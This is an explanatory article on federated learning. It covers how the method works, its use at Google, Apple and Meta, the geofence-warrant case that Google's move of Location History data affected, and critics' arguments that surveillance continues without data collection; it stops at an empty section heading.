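# Federated learning, surveillance and the concentration of power in AI

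## How federated learning works

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many phones, hospitals or companies hold, without first gathering that data into one readable store. One organisation, the coordinator, sends the current model to the data holders, known as clients. Each client trains the model a little on its own records and sends back the resulting change, called an update. The coordinator combines the updates into a better model and repeats the process. Researchers at Google named the method in 2016, and Google, Apple and Meta have since built systems that run it on consumer phones. It appeals on privacy grounds because a company can learn from private messages without collecting them. It also raises the political question of whether a company that no longer has to hoard data to train a model loses some of its hold over the people the data describes, or over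 AI itself.

Federated learning is easiest to understand by comparison with the usual way of training a model. A machine-learning model is a set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit a body of examples. Usually a company copies the examples to its own data centre. A program takes a small batch of them, measures the model's error, and works out which way each parameter would have to move to reduce it. This list of directions and sizes is the gradient. The program shifts every parameter a little in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent. Large jobs run on many machines, but the machines belong to one cluster, and any of them can read any part of the data. The company can also use its copy for other purposes for as long as it keeps it.

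*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed leaving data on people's phones and training models there. It focused on data that a company might do better not to copy, such as all the photos people take and everything they type, including passwords. This data is valuable for training because public substitutes are poor. For example, people do not chat the way they write Wikipedia articles. Typed text also comes with its own labels, since the next word someone types is the correct answer for a model learning to predict it.

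### One round of training

Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The coordinator picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ examples, runs gradient descent on those examples for a set number of passes and returns its own version of the model, $w^k_{t+1}$. The coordinator then averages the versions, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data:

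$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the clients in the round hold. The new model $w_{t+1}$ goes to a fresh random selection of clients to start the next round.

Suppose the model is a single number, currently 1.0, that estimates some quantity phones record. Three phones each move their copy of this number halfway towards the average of their own examples. This is one step of gradient descent if the error is half the squared distance and the step size is one half.

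| Phone | Examples | Average of its examples | Model it returns | Weight | Weight × model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| B | 30 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| C | 60 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The last column adds up to 1.05, which is the new model. A plain average of the three returned numbers would have been about 1.07, because phone A, with 10 examples, would have counted as much as phone C, with 60. The phones could instead send only their differences from the old model (+0.2, −0.1 and +0.1). The weighted average of these is +0.05, and adding it to the old model gives 1.05 again.

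The ordinary method, which copies all 100 examples to one machine, would have given the same result. The overall average is 1.10, and moving halfway there from 1.0 gives 1.05. The two methods match exactly whenever every client takes part and takes a single step over all its data before the averaging. McMahan and colleagues deliberately gave up this exact match by letting each phone take many steps between messages. Phones in their setting could upload at 1 MB per second or less, and took part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, so communication limited training far more than computation did. Compared with sending a gradient after every step, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of between 10 and 100.

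It was not obvious that federated averaging would work, because averaging two separately trained neural networks can produce a very bad one. In one experiment, two networks for recognising handwritten digits were each trained on 600 examples of their own. Averaging them gave a bad model when they began from different random starting values, but when they began from the same values, the average did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this condition because every client in a round starts from the same model.

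In a working system, the coordinator does more than average the phones' updates. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by several dozen researchers, describes the usual sequence. A phone checks in when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The coordinator chooses some of these phones and sends them the model and a training program. The phones run the program, and the coordinator collects their updates, though it may drop the slowest phones. It then uses the updates to change the shared model. An engineer at the coordinator monitors the process and decides when to stop. By the survey's estimate, a typical job uses 50 to 5,000 phones per round, runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds and takes one to ten days.

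Real jobs can take longer. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model that Google trained on its older system for Gboard, its phone keyboard. Training took 38 days and 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round. Over that time Google's servers detected 35.5 million phones that were available for training. About 24 per cent of them, 8.5 million, contributed, and another 20.5 million never received any work. Phones were most likely to receive work if they were available often, or at hours when few others were.

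Which phones are included in the average affects whom the model serves. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen et al., 2021), which describes Meta's system, reports that slow phones tended to have the most training examples, so a coordinator that discards late updates loses a good deal of the data. In the paper's tests, discarding them raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by 53 per cent for clients in the 99th percentile. Meta's system avoids this problem by not using rounds. Each phone sends its update when it finishes training, and the coordinator changes the model as soon as enough updates have arrived. An update counts for less if the model has changed in the meantime, but still counts for more if the phone trained on more examples.

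### Phones, institutions and purely local processing

Everything so far describes cross-device training, in which the clients are millions of consumer devices. In cross-silo training the clients are institutions, typically two to a hundred of them. Avent and colleagues described the practical differences. Institutions are nearly always online, the coordinator can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. A phone will probably take part only once in a given job, the coordinator is not supposed to address it individually, and in any round 5 per cent or more of the phones drop out.

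Hospitals have used cross-silo training on medical records, and banks have used it to detect fraud. A briefing from data protection authorities in the European Union (2025) cites brain tumours as a case where no single site had enough data for training. A single company may also use cross-silo training when it cannot move data between regions. Sometimes the institutions hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one town might. They then have to exchange intermediate calculations because they have no matching models to average.

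The difference affects participants' power as well as the engineering. A hospital in a group of ten is a named partner, and the others would notice if it refused to take part, but nobody would notice if the owner of one phone among 35 million refused.

Many phone features do not use federated learning. When McMahan and Ramage (2017) publicly announced the method in *Federated Learning*, they contrasted it with models that are stored on the phone and only make predictions there. This on-device processing sends nothing back for training. A phone can also adapt a model to its owner and keep the result on the device.

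*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Apple engineers, describes a case between the two. It involves a speech recogniser that builds a personal language model on each phone. To find out which settings made the personalisation work best, Apple's servers sent several to the phones, which tried them on locally stored examples and reported accuracy scores. Apple's staff then chose the next settings to try. The examples never left the phone, but the scores did, along with a count of how many records the phone held. Only phones whose owners had joined Apple's data collection programme took part, and the owners could look up in their phone's settings what had gone to Apple. Apple has good reason to say that the speech data stayed on the device, although the device did send Apple information derived from it.

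### What the companies use it for

Google first tested the method in Gboard. According to McMahan and Ramage, when the keyboard suggested a search, the phone stored the context and whether the person tapped the suggestion, and federated learning used that history to improve later suggestions. Google then used the method to predict the next word, suggest emoji, select text on Android and propose replies in its Messages app. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Google's engineers called federated averaging the main algorithm they ran in production and thought the system was ready for tens of millions of phones.

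Apple has used federated learning for its QuickType keyboard and for the part of the iPhone that recognises "Hey Siri". A more recent application chooses an app when someone asks the voice assistant for, say, music without naming one. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) simulated the training on about 788,000 examples before trying it on phones. An ordinary centrally trained model picked the right app 85.6 per cent of the time. The federated version, with noise added for privacy, reached 85.2 per cent when each round used 10,000 simulated phones and 83 per cent when it used 1,000. The loss from federation can evidently be small if enough phones take part. However, the simulation relied on a central store of examples, so Apple still needed one.

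Meta trained a next-word model with the system that Huba and colleagues built, over a population of nearly 100 million devices. A year later, Meta (2022) still listed federated learning with privacy noise among the technologies it was "evaluating", and said that developing a model this way took several orders of magnitude longer than in a data centre. Meta's design also combined data that stayed on the phone with user data already on its servers, so the company could adopt federated learning and still collect user data. In *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), Meta's engineers applied a similar architecture to statistics. Each phone computes a result from its own data, and Meta receives the combined result. This takes only one or a few rounds because there is no model to train.

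All of these are small models that power a feature. Daly, Eichner and colleagues reported in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that federated systems could reliably train models with millions of parameters, at a time when large language models had up to hundreds of billions. The phones' limited memory and processing power had become the main obstacle to training larger models.

### From a rule about place to a rule about control

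The word "private" in Apple's title refers to protections added to the basic recipe, which gives less privacy than it may seem to. Ji and colleagues write that federated learning "on its own does not provide privacy", since updates carry information about the data behind them. In the three-phone example, phone A moved the model by 0.2. Anyone who sees that update and knows that the phone moved the model halfway to the average of its examples can work out that the average is 1.4.

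Engineers have three main remedies. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinator see only the sum of many updates. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the released result, which engineers achieve by adding random noise. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents.

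Trusted execution environments (TEEs) have changed what the term "federated learning" covers. In 2019 Avent and colleagues defined it as several clients solving a machine-learning problem together under a coordinator, with each client's raw data "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". Clients could send only "focused updates", which contain no more information than the task needs and which the coordinator intends to combine immediately.

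Daly and colleagues, also at Google, proposed a new definition in 2024. It keeps the clients and the coordinator but drops the condition on where data is kept. Instead, a complete system "should enable clients to maintain full control over their data", over which programs ("workloads") may use it, and over how far those programs anonymise what they release. The system should also give users appropriate transparency and control. Their goals for 2025 onwards allow the data to be on the device or in the cloud, provided that only specific programs can access it and that the client can withdraw access at once or the access soon expires.

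Convenience was not the only reason to change the older practice, under which users had almost no way to check what happened to their updates on the coordinator's servers. A dishonest company could have studied the updates one by one, even though the raw data stayed on users' devices. Calling a system federated had also never been enough to tell anyone how private it was.

It is harder for outsiders to check whether a system meets the 2024 definition than the 2019 one. Instead of checking only whether raw data leaves the phone, they have to know which programs can open the data after it leaves and what those programs release. The 2024 definition also describes only what a system "should" do. Daly and her co-authors said they did not want to draw a hard line around what counts, so a system can be called federated learning even if its users have much less than full control.

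Practice has now changed along with the definition. In September 2026 Daly and colleagues described the system that now trains Gboard models, in which phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it to TEEs on Google's servers. This system meets the 2024 definition of federated learning but not the 2019 one. Regulators were still using the older idea in 2025, when the European Union briefing explained federated learning as sharing model updates instead of raw data. The statement that "the data stays on the device" was true of Gboard's training as Google announced it in 2017 but is false of the system Google described in 2026, so its truth depends on the system and the date.

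### Seeing, inferring and deciding

In the case of the three phones, nobody outside them has read any of the 100 examples, but the coordinator can work out phone A's average if it receives the updates individually. The coordinator alone also decided to train this model, on this quantity, for its own purposes. Who can see the data, what someone can infer about people from the results, and who decides what to train are separate questions, and a remedy for one may not address the others. Secure aggregation, for example, would hide phone A's number inside a total, but the coordinator would still choose the model.

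Much of the disagreement over federated learning comes from people answering one of these questions and assuming the others are settled. The word "surveillance" encourages this because it suggests a person watching. In *Surveillance*, a survey of the concept, the sociologist Lyon (2022) defines it as "the focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for the sake of influence, management, protection or direction. Lyon points out that an organisation can make people visible without any operator being aware of particular individuals, for instance by sorting a population into groups and treating each group differently. He also allows that surveillance may protect people, so the word does not necessarily imply wrongdoing.

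The more worrying part of that definition, systematic attention to people's details in order to influence, manage or control them, is the part that matters for federated learning. Whether a keyboard model counts as surveillance in this sense depends both on who reads what people type and on what the company does with what the model has learned.

Concentration of power means that a few organisations decide what AI gets built, from whose data, for what use and on whose terms. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, a small number of companies and countries control most of the computing infrastructure, talent and datasets that frontier AI requires, and decisions taken in "a handful of boardrooms" could shape its course worldwide. Of these resources, federated learning directly affects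 only the datasets. It changes where the data is stored or which programs can open it, but a company that no longer holds the data may still be the only one able to train on it.

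## The case for keeping data on the device

Supporters of federated learning answer that not holding the data is very valuable in itself, whoever does the training. They usually present their case as four privacy principles, which Daly and colleagues list in a 2024 paper and credit to a 2021 article by Bonawitz and others at Google. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the core of the argument to one of the first federated learning papers, from 2016, which drew on a 2012 White House report about consumer privacy.

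### Four principles

Federated learning is designed around data minimisation, the principle that each party should see no more than its job requires at any point in the system. For example, devices send updates instead of messages, and only the engineers who requested a computation see the result.

Anonymisation requires a finished model to be nearly the same whether or not any particular person took part. A company can achieve this without limiting what it collects, by training on a central store of messages and adding enough noise that the model doesn't expose anyone. It might also collect no messages at all and still ship a keyboard that completes "my address is" with the street of someone who helped to train it.

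Transparency and control mean that people know what data a company uses, how and for what purpose, both before and after the company uses it, and can at least refuse immediate use of their data. Verifiability means that someone can check these claims, ideally the users themselves as well as outside auditors and the company.

Google's engineers do not claim to have met all four. According to Daly and colleagues, federated systems up to 2020 kept data on devices but gave no formal guarantee of anonymity. Between 2021 and 2024, cryptographic methods also hid individual updates from an honest-but-curious coordinator, which follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. In the same period, Google launched more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy. Their privacy budgets ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, where a smaller number means a stronger guarantee. At 0.994, one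 person's participation can change the probability of any given outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. At 13.69, the factor is roughly 880,000. These are worst-case limits and the real effect may be far smaller, but a limit of 880,000 guarantees very little. The guarantees also depend on Google's server adding the noise as promised.

The same engineers recorded no progress on verifiability between the two periods. Outsiders could read the code where a company had published it, but confirming that a given phone was running it was "possible but difficult".

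### Data that nobody else holds

The main argument for keeping data on the device is minimisation, because a company cannot lose or hand over data it never had. If a company keeps a readable copy of everything its customers type, a thief who gets into its servers can take everyone's messages at once, and an employee can look up a former partner. A new manager can decide to use text collected for improving spelling suggestions to sell advertisements, and the police can demand the copy with a court order. The company can write rules against some of this, but it can later change those rules while it still holds the copy. In federated learning as researchers defined it in 2019, the company has no such copy.

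The protection is stronger against some of these dangers than others. Thieves can still steal messages from a phone, or records from a hospital in a federated group, but they have to attack each one separately. A curious employee sees only combined results, provided the system discards the individual updates. Reusing the data for another purpose is harder, because the company has to write a new training job and send it to the phones instead of querying a table it already has. The company can still do this, since the coordinator alone decides which jobs to send.

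Federated learning does not protect data that a company also stores centrally, as both Apple and Meta did. It does reduce how much more data such companies add to their central stores.

### The end of a police search

Only the danger from the state has been tested by a real event, when Google moved the very sensitive records in its Location History feature to users' phones. The feature has nothing to do with training a shared model, so the move tests the argument about possession without the complications of model updates and noise.

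Google's Location History logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could sometimes identify which floor of a building the phone was on. The feature was off by default, but Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, and more than 500 million did. Until recently, Google kept all of this data in one central repository.

That repository made a new kind of police search possible. Police normally ask for the records of a particular suspect, but a "geofence" warrant requires a company to report whose phones were in a given place at a given time. According to the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google received its first such warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber also received them, but only Google is known to have responded.

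The case that reached the Court began with an armed robbery at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. The police interviewed witnesses and watched camera footage but had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant covering a circle with a 150-metre radius for one hour. Google first gave them anonymised data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, inside and outside the circle, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential area straight afterwards.

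The records also exposed people who had only been nearby. Three of the nine phones had travelled to or from places that included homes, a school and a hospital. Justice Jackson noted in a separate opinion that the police had first asked for further data on all 19 phones and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. Google therefore held the records and also decided, with little supervision from a judge, how much of them the state would see. Supporters of data minimisation would say that no private company should be in that position.

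Other warrants reached much further. Google (2026), in a brief to the Supreme Court, described one that captured more than a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. Another covered large parts of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days. Google persuaded courts to reject both. Since 2022 it had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants, and in over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied. These objections show that a company can protect people whose data it holds if it chooses to make the effort, but it has to do so one warrant at a time.

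In December 2023 Google announced that it would store Location History on users' phones. By July 2025 it had deleted the records on its servers or moved them to the phones, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. Google had an interest in saying so, but the federal government, which was defending the use of these warrants, agreed, and Chatrie's lawyers offered no contrary evidence. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the Court should not have taken the case because the procedure was "now-obsolete".

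This is strong evidence for the supporters' case. The police can still get a warrant for the phone of someone they already suspect. They cannot search the location records of half a billion phones to find out who was near a credit union on a particular afternoon, because nobody holds those records in one place. The change can also make some crimes harder to solve. The geofence search led police to Chatrie when other methods had failed, and he later confessed, though the Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work.

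The effect is also limited to the data that moved. Google says it still stores emails, documents, photographs and search histories in the cloud. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) mentions warrants used to find out from Google who typed particular search terms, and cites Starbucks as another company whose app collects precise locations, with no specific limit on how long they are kept. The police could seek any of this data.

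Even Location History does not always stay only on the device, because people can choose to back it up to Google's servers. According to Reason's *Controversial Geofence Warrants Face Supreme Court Challenge* (2026), Google encrypts these backups so that it cannot read them. The privacy argument is then that Google cannot open the data, rather than that it does not have the data, and this is also the argument for the system Google now uses to train Gboard. However, Google does not need to open a backup, whereas training requires a program on the server that can open the data.

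### Where the warrants stand in law

On 29 June 2026, almost a year after Google had finished moving the data, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars unreasonable searches. The Court reached this conclusion even though the police had obtained only a couple of hours of data and a company held it. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose their constitutional protection for information they hand to a business, such as a bank. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, refused to apply the doctrine to location records, reasoning that people do not really "share" them just by using their phones normally.

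The justices did not decide whether the warrant itself was valid and returned that question to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which has set oral argument for 9 December 2026. The appeals court for the Fifth Circuit has already held, in another case, that such warrants are always unconstitutional, and judges there are refusing to sign them. The law professor Orin Kerr thinks the Fifth Circuit is wrong. In Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026), he predicts that the Fourth Circuit will disagree with it and that the dispute may well return to the Supreme Court. Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because courts generally admit evidence that the police obtained in good faith under a warrant.

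Since the ruling, the police normally need a warrant for location records whether they are on a server or a phone, but keeping them on the phone still gives more protection. A court can issue a warrant, and a later court can read the rule more narrowly, but neither can make a company produce records it does not have. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so the ruling did not affect Google's terms, which had allowed it to use location records for its own purposes, including targeted advertising. When Google moved the records onto users' phones, it gave up its own access to them as well.

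### Small datasets and shared models

Supporters also argue that federated learning gives more power to those who have some data but too little to train a good model alone. For example, a hospital that sees a handful of patients with a rare cancer each year could send its scans to a company or a large university, which would then control the collection and anything built from it, or it could do without a model. With federated learning, it can keep its records, train jointly with other hospitals and get a share in a model that none of them could have made alone. It can also refuse to join the next project, which would achieve much less if someone else already had a copy of its records.

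The standard example is EXAM, a model for patients arriving in emergency departments with COVID-19 symptoms. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) described it in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*. Twenty institutions around the world trained it on vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-rays to predict how much oxygen a patient would need 24 and 72 hours later. It achieved an average area under the curve (AUC) of more than 0.92. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

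EXAM's average AUC across the participating sites was 16 per cent higher than that of models each site had trained on its own patients. The gap was 38 per cent on a measure of how well a model worked on patients from elsewhere. At the largest hospital that had taken no part in the training, EXAM identified 95 per cent of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out those outcomes for 88 per cent of the others. A site's own model is the right comparison for the argument about power, because a hospital that refuses to give up its data is left with that model.

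A year later, a much larger group trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive and fairly rare brain tumour, on MRI scans. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, reported results from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. They began with a model trained on public data from 231 patients. The federated model was 33 per cent better than this first model at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would aim to remove, and 23 per cent better at outlining the tumour's full extent. The improvement shows how much useful data hospitals held outside public collections. It does not show that federated training is as good as pooling the same scans, because the federated model had learned from about 27 times as many patients as the first model.

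In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms with the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) sent competing tumour-outlining programs to 32 institutions and tested them there, without collecting the scans. The programs worked well on average but failed badly on some kinds of data. A hospital whose patients resemble those cases would want to know this before relying on a shared model, and it can find out without giving its scans to the developer. This gives the hospital a modest form of power, probably a more dependable one than a vote in a consortium, whose members still have to settle who picks the task and who owns the result.

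European officials have accepted much of the privacy argument. In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data, called federated learning "a promising approach". Its *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) argues that the method reduces privacy risks because raw data stays with its sources. That reasoning covers the hospital studies and Gboard's older system, but it does not automatically extend to a system in which phones upload their training data, even if encrypted. Google would need a different argument to claim the endorsement for such a system.

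### What the case assumes

Location History is the supporters' best evidence partly because it avoids the hardest problem in federated learning, which is that a phone helping to train a model has to send something derived from its owner's data. A phone that stores a travel diary for its owner need not send Google anything. The argument based on data a company does not hold therefore applies in full to federated learning only if the updates reveal little about the people whose data produced them, and early systems did not guarantee this.

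The argument also assumes that someone can check the company's promises. In the Location History case, Google's claim was tested in a lawsuit against a government that would have gained from proving it false. Few promises about a phone keyboard will be tested that way.

The argument about power depends on whether holding data confers power. Police could use geofence searches because Google held the movements of hundreds of millions of people in one central store, and the searches ended when Google gave that store up. The medical results suggest that hospitals preserve some independence by keeping their data. The effect on Google's own power is harder to judge, because it gave up the store by its own decision and still runs the app that records people's movements.

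## The case that surveillance continues without data collection

People's phones still record where they go, even though Google no longer keeps the records. Some critics of privacy technology accept that a company in this position has given up the data, but argue that it can still sort and influence people.

Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) make this case most fully in *You Still See Me*. All three know the technology well. One has written code for differential privacy libraries, and another has built systems that compute on encrypted data. They assume that the techniques work as promised and that companies never possess anyone's personal data. They object to what the techniques then make possible. Most privacy laws apply when an organisation collects, holds or processes data about identifiable people, so a company that can get the value of the data without doing any of this faces fewer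 rules and has a reason to use more data.

### Data that used to be out of reach

Their clearest example is a 2018 sale that did not involve federated learning. By their account, Mastercard sold Google customer data that showed how Google's advertisements affected shopping in physical stores. Companies are usually reluctant to pool such records because a leak would expose their customers and because the records are worth money. A cryptographic method called private set intersection removes both obstacles by letting two organisations find the people who appear on both of their encrypted lists without showing each other the lists. Google described its arrangement as "double-blind" encryption that stopped either company from seeing the other's identifiable customers. Google could still learn whether an advertisement led to a purchase, when, and for how much.

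Institutions that hold different facts about the same people, such as the bank and the shop in one town, need the same kind of matching before they can use federated learning. They first find the customers they share, then train on a combination of facts that neither had before, such as advertisements seen and goods bought.

The argument also applies to phones. Supporters value federated learning because it lets a company learn from what people type without copying it. Yew and colleagues would point out that, without federated learning, the company would have had to leave much of this data alone.

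Yew and colleagues also expect responsibility to become harder to assign. European law gives most duties to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and fewer to a "processor" that works on the controller's instructions. A company that uses federated learning can say that it never touched the data. Someone could even argue that the phone's owner is the controller, a possibility they take from the legal scholar Michael Veale. They also quote Microsoft's description of federated learning as "an innovative approach to machine learning for compliance", which shows how one large company has marketed it.

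The evidence cited that companies shift blame comes from complaints about ordinary cloud software in European schools. According to the complaints, Microsoft called itself the processor and the school districts the controllers, although Microsoft set the terms and the schools often lacked the staff to audit anything. This makes the worry reasonable, but it is not a case of federated learning letting anyone avoid responsibility.

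### Learning about people who never took part

The Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman makes a simpler version of the argument in *Interview with Jaap-Henk Hoepman* (2025), published by CPDP, a yearly privacy conference in Brussels. He contrasts federated learning with an iPhone that sorts its owner's photos by the faces in them, which happens on the phone and benefits the owner. Federated learning also works locally, but it observes many people's behaviour to build a collective model, for example of how north-western Europeans typically use the messaging app Signal. Companies can then use the model for purposes that harm those people or society. Hoepman grants that differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the result, protects each participant "strictly speaking", but he thinks inferences about the group can still affect individuals.

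Suppose 10,000 people let their phones contribute to a study of sleep. Of these, 2,000 often type after midnight, and 1,200 of them (60 per cent) have a sleep disorder. Among the other 8,000 people, 400 (5 per cent) have one. Before releasing the figure of 1,200, the company adds random noise that typically shifts it by about ten. This gives a privacy budget of 0.1 for that figure, so one person's participation can change the probability of any released result by a factor of at most about 1.1. That is a much stronger guarantee than any Google has reported for its keyboard models. The rate the company publishes will still usually fall between about 59.5 and 60.5 per cent.

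Dana, for example, refused to join the study. Someone who knows nothing about her habits would put her chance of having a sleep disorder at 16 per cent, the rate for the whole group. Someone who knows that she types after midnight can put it at 60 per cent, and her refusal made no difference to that estimate. The noise still worked as intended, because it was meant only to hide whether a particular participant has the disorder. An insurer could charge Dana more because of the 60 per cent estimate. It would also charge more to the two in five people with her habit who don't have the disorder.

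Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, has also said that what people learn from a statistical database can sometimes harm an individual "even if this individual is not in the database" (quoted in Yew and colleagues). Nobody could remove this effect without making the statistics useless, because an insurer that learns smoking causes cancer also learns something about every smoker.

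Yew and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argued in 2021 that data is relational. Privacy law mostly deals with the relationship between a person and the company that collects their data, but much of the data's value to the company comes from what it reveals about other, similar people. Consent cannot deal with this, because the people who contributed to the sleep study had no authority to agree on Dana's behalf. Viljoen's account explains why the critics do not regard better anonymisation as an answer. With the same privacy budget, a more accurate model protects its contributors no worse than a poor one, but it lets whoever uses it act more precisely on everyone else.

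This argument is limited because someone has to know that Dana types after midnight before applying the figure to her. If the insurer collects that information, it is conducting ordinary surveillance, whatever method produced the statistics. Surveillance without collection would require Dana's own phone to apply the model and then act on the result on someone else's behalf.

### FLoC and Topics

Google proposed something close to this for advertising with Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which it tested in its Chrome browser in 2021. Chrome applied a fixed formula to the list of sites a person had recently visited to produce a code shared by thousands of people with similar browsing. Websites could request the code from Chrome and use it to choose advertisements. Google meant FLoC to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies follow people from site to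 site. Despite the name, the version Google tested did not use federated learning, because browsers did not train a shared model or send Google updates for one.

After critics warned that the codes could reveal sensitive interests and help trackers recognise individual browsers, Google dropped FLoC in January 2022 and proposed Topics instead. With Topics, Chrome used each week's browsing to pick a few subjects from a fixed list, such as fitness or travel, and gave some of them to advertisers. In *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), Maria Helen Murphy, a legal scholar, and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties report that after several years of testing and scrutiny by regulators, Google retired Topics and other parts of its "Privacy Sandbox" because too few advertising companies had adopted them.

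Murphy and Shrishak say that one could reasonably call the project "privacy washing", since it kept the prediction and targeting of behaviour in another form. They have a good case under Lyon's definition of surveillance, because the browser inferred its owner's interests from the pages they read and advertisers used the result to influence them. However, telling a website that a visitor likes travel reveals far less than giving a tracker a list of the pages the visitor has read, so Topics could be an improvement on cookies and still be surveillance.

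The FLoC episode is evidence about on-device processing and is relevant to federated learning only by analogy. A company could use federated learning to train a model that predicts which advertisements people will click, then have phones run it on their owners' browsing histories. The company would have a better targeting system than FLoC without collecting those histories.

### Monitoring at work

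Employees find it harder to refuse surveillance than people browsing the web do. *The “Privacy” Trap* (Longiaru, Negrón and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief published in October 2025 by the research institute Data & Society and two labour organisations, argues that employers can use "privacy-preserving" AI to analyse workers and make predictions about them without handling personal data, and so comply with privacy laws while still controlling people in harmful ways. Seema Patel, a law professor and co-author of the brief, explained in UC Law San Francisco's *Do ‘Privacy-Preserving’ Technologies Harm Workers?* (2025) that protecting workers' data does not necessarily protect workers. She wants lawmakers to stop responding to each new technique and instead address workers' weak bargaining position and what the brief calls the "employer surveillance prerogative".

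A company could use federated learning to monitor people without collecting their raw data. Suppose a chain of warehouses trains a model on sensors that its staff wear, and the model predicts who will slow down in the next hour. The sensor readings stay on each device, and the company receives only a model. It then installs the model on the same devices, which prompt workers to speed up or alert a supervisor. No manager has seen a readable record of anyone's movements, but the staff work under closer control than before.

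Researchers have proposed uses that come close to this. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) suggests monitoring workers' cognitive load, or how hard they have to think. It acknowledges that the necessary eye tracking, cameras and keystroke monitors raise privacy problems, but says that federated learning "can prevent privacy intrusions" and promote job satisfaction, creativity and productivity. Here federated learning is used to justify monitoring that might otherwise look unacceptable, as Yew and colleagues predicted. The survey does not say how an employer would respond to a worker whose cognitive load was low.

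Still, the workplace case is largely a warning about the future. In an email promoting the brief, Longiaru wrote of what corporations "could" do with the new techniques if nobody checks them. Many employers don't need such elaborate techniques. EPIC's *Worker Privacy*, a page by an American campaign group, describes monitoring software that sends employers workers' screenshots, emails and locations, and always-on cameras in Amazon's delivery vans. An employer that can lawfully read the screenshots gains little from federated learning, which is more tempting where the law limits what an employer may collect.

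Workers could also lose a way to challenge their employers. Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by using their right under European law to see the data a company holds about them, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, the German news site netzpolitik.org's running coverage of planned changes to that law. *Data Laws at Work*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, notes that scholars tend to assume such access would let workers challenge employers through existing legal routes. If the sensor readings never reached the employer, or the devices deleted them after training, drivers might receive very little when they asked for their records. They should still be able to ask for any alert or score that the employer received about them.

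### Apple's photo scanning

Moving Location History data to people's phones ended one kind of police search. Apple's plan for detecting images of child sexual abuse would have moved part of the search onto the phone.

Many companies that store photos online scan them on their own servers. In 2021, Apple proposed doing part of this work on the phone, before a photo reached iCloud. A program called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code, and a cryptographic process would compare it with codes for known abuse images from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Apple would learn nothing about photos that did not match, and could look at suspected matches only after an account had more than a set number of them. Judged by how much data Apple would see, the design was better than scanning every photo on a server.

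Critics said that attackers could fool the system, that it could flag innocent photos, and that others could use it for surveillance. The last objection would hold even if the cryptography had no flaws, because a phone that compares its owner's photos with one list of forbidden images can compare them with another, and a government might demand a list that included images used by its political opponents. Apple paused the plan, then abandoned it. Murphy and Shrishak report that Apple's director of user privacy concluded in 2023 that the company could not have implemented it "without ultimately imperilling the security and privacy" of its users.

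Apple was not training a model on people's photos, so this was not federated learning either. It still supports the critics' general point better than the other two cases, because Apple came to agree that strong limits on what it could see would not make its own system safe. The case also shows that people can stop such a project if the company announces it beforehand, though employees seldom get that opportunity.

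### When a model or an update counts as personal data

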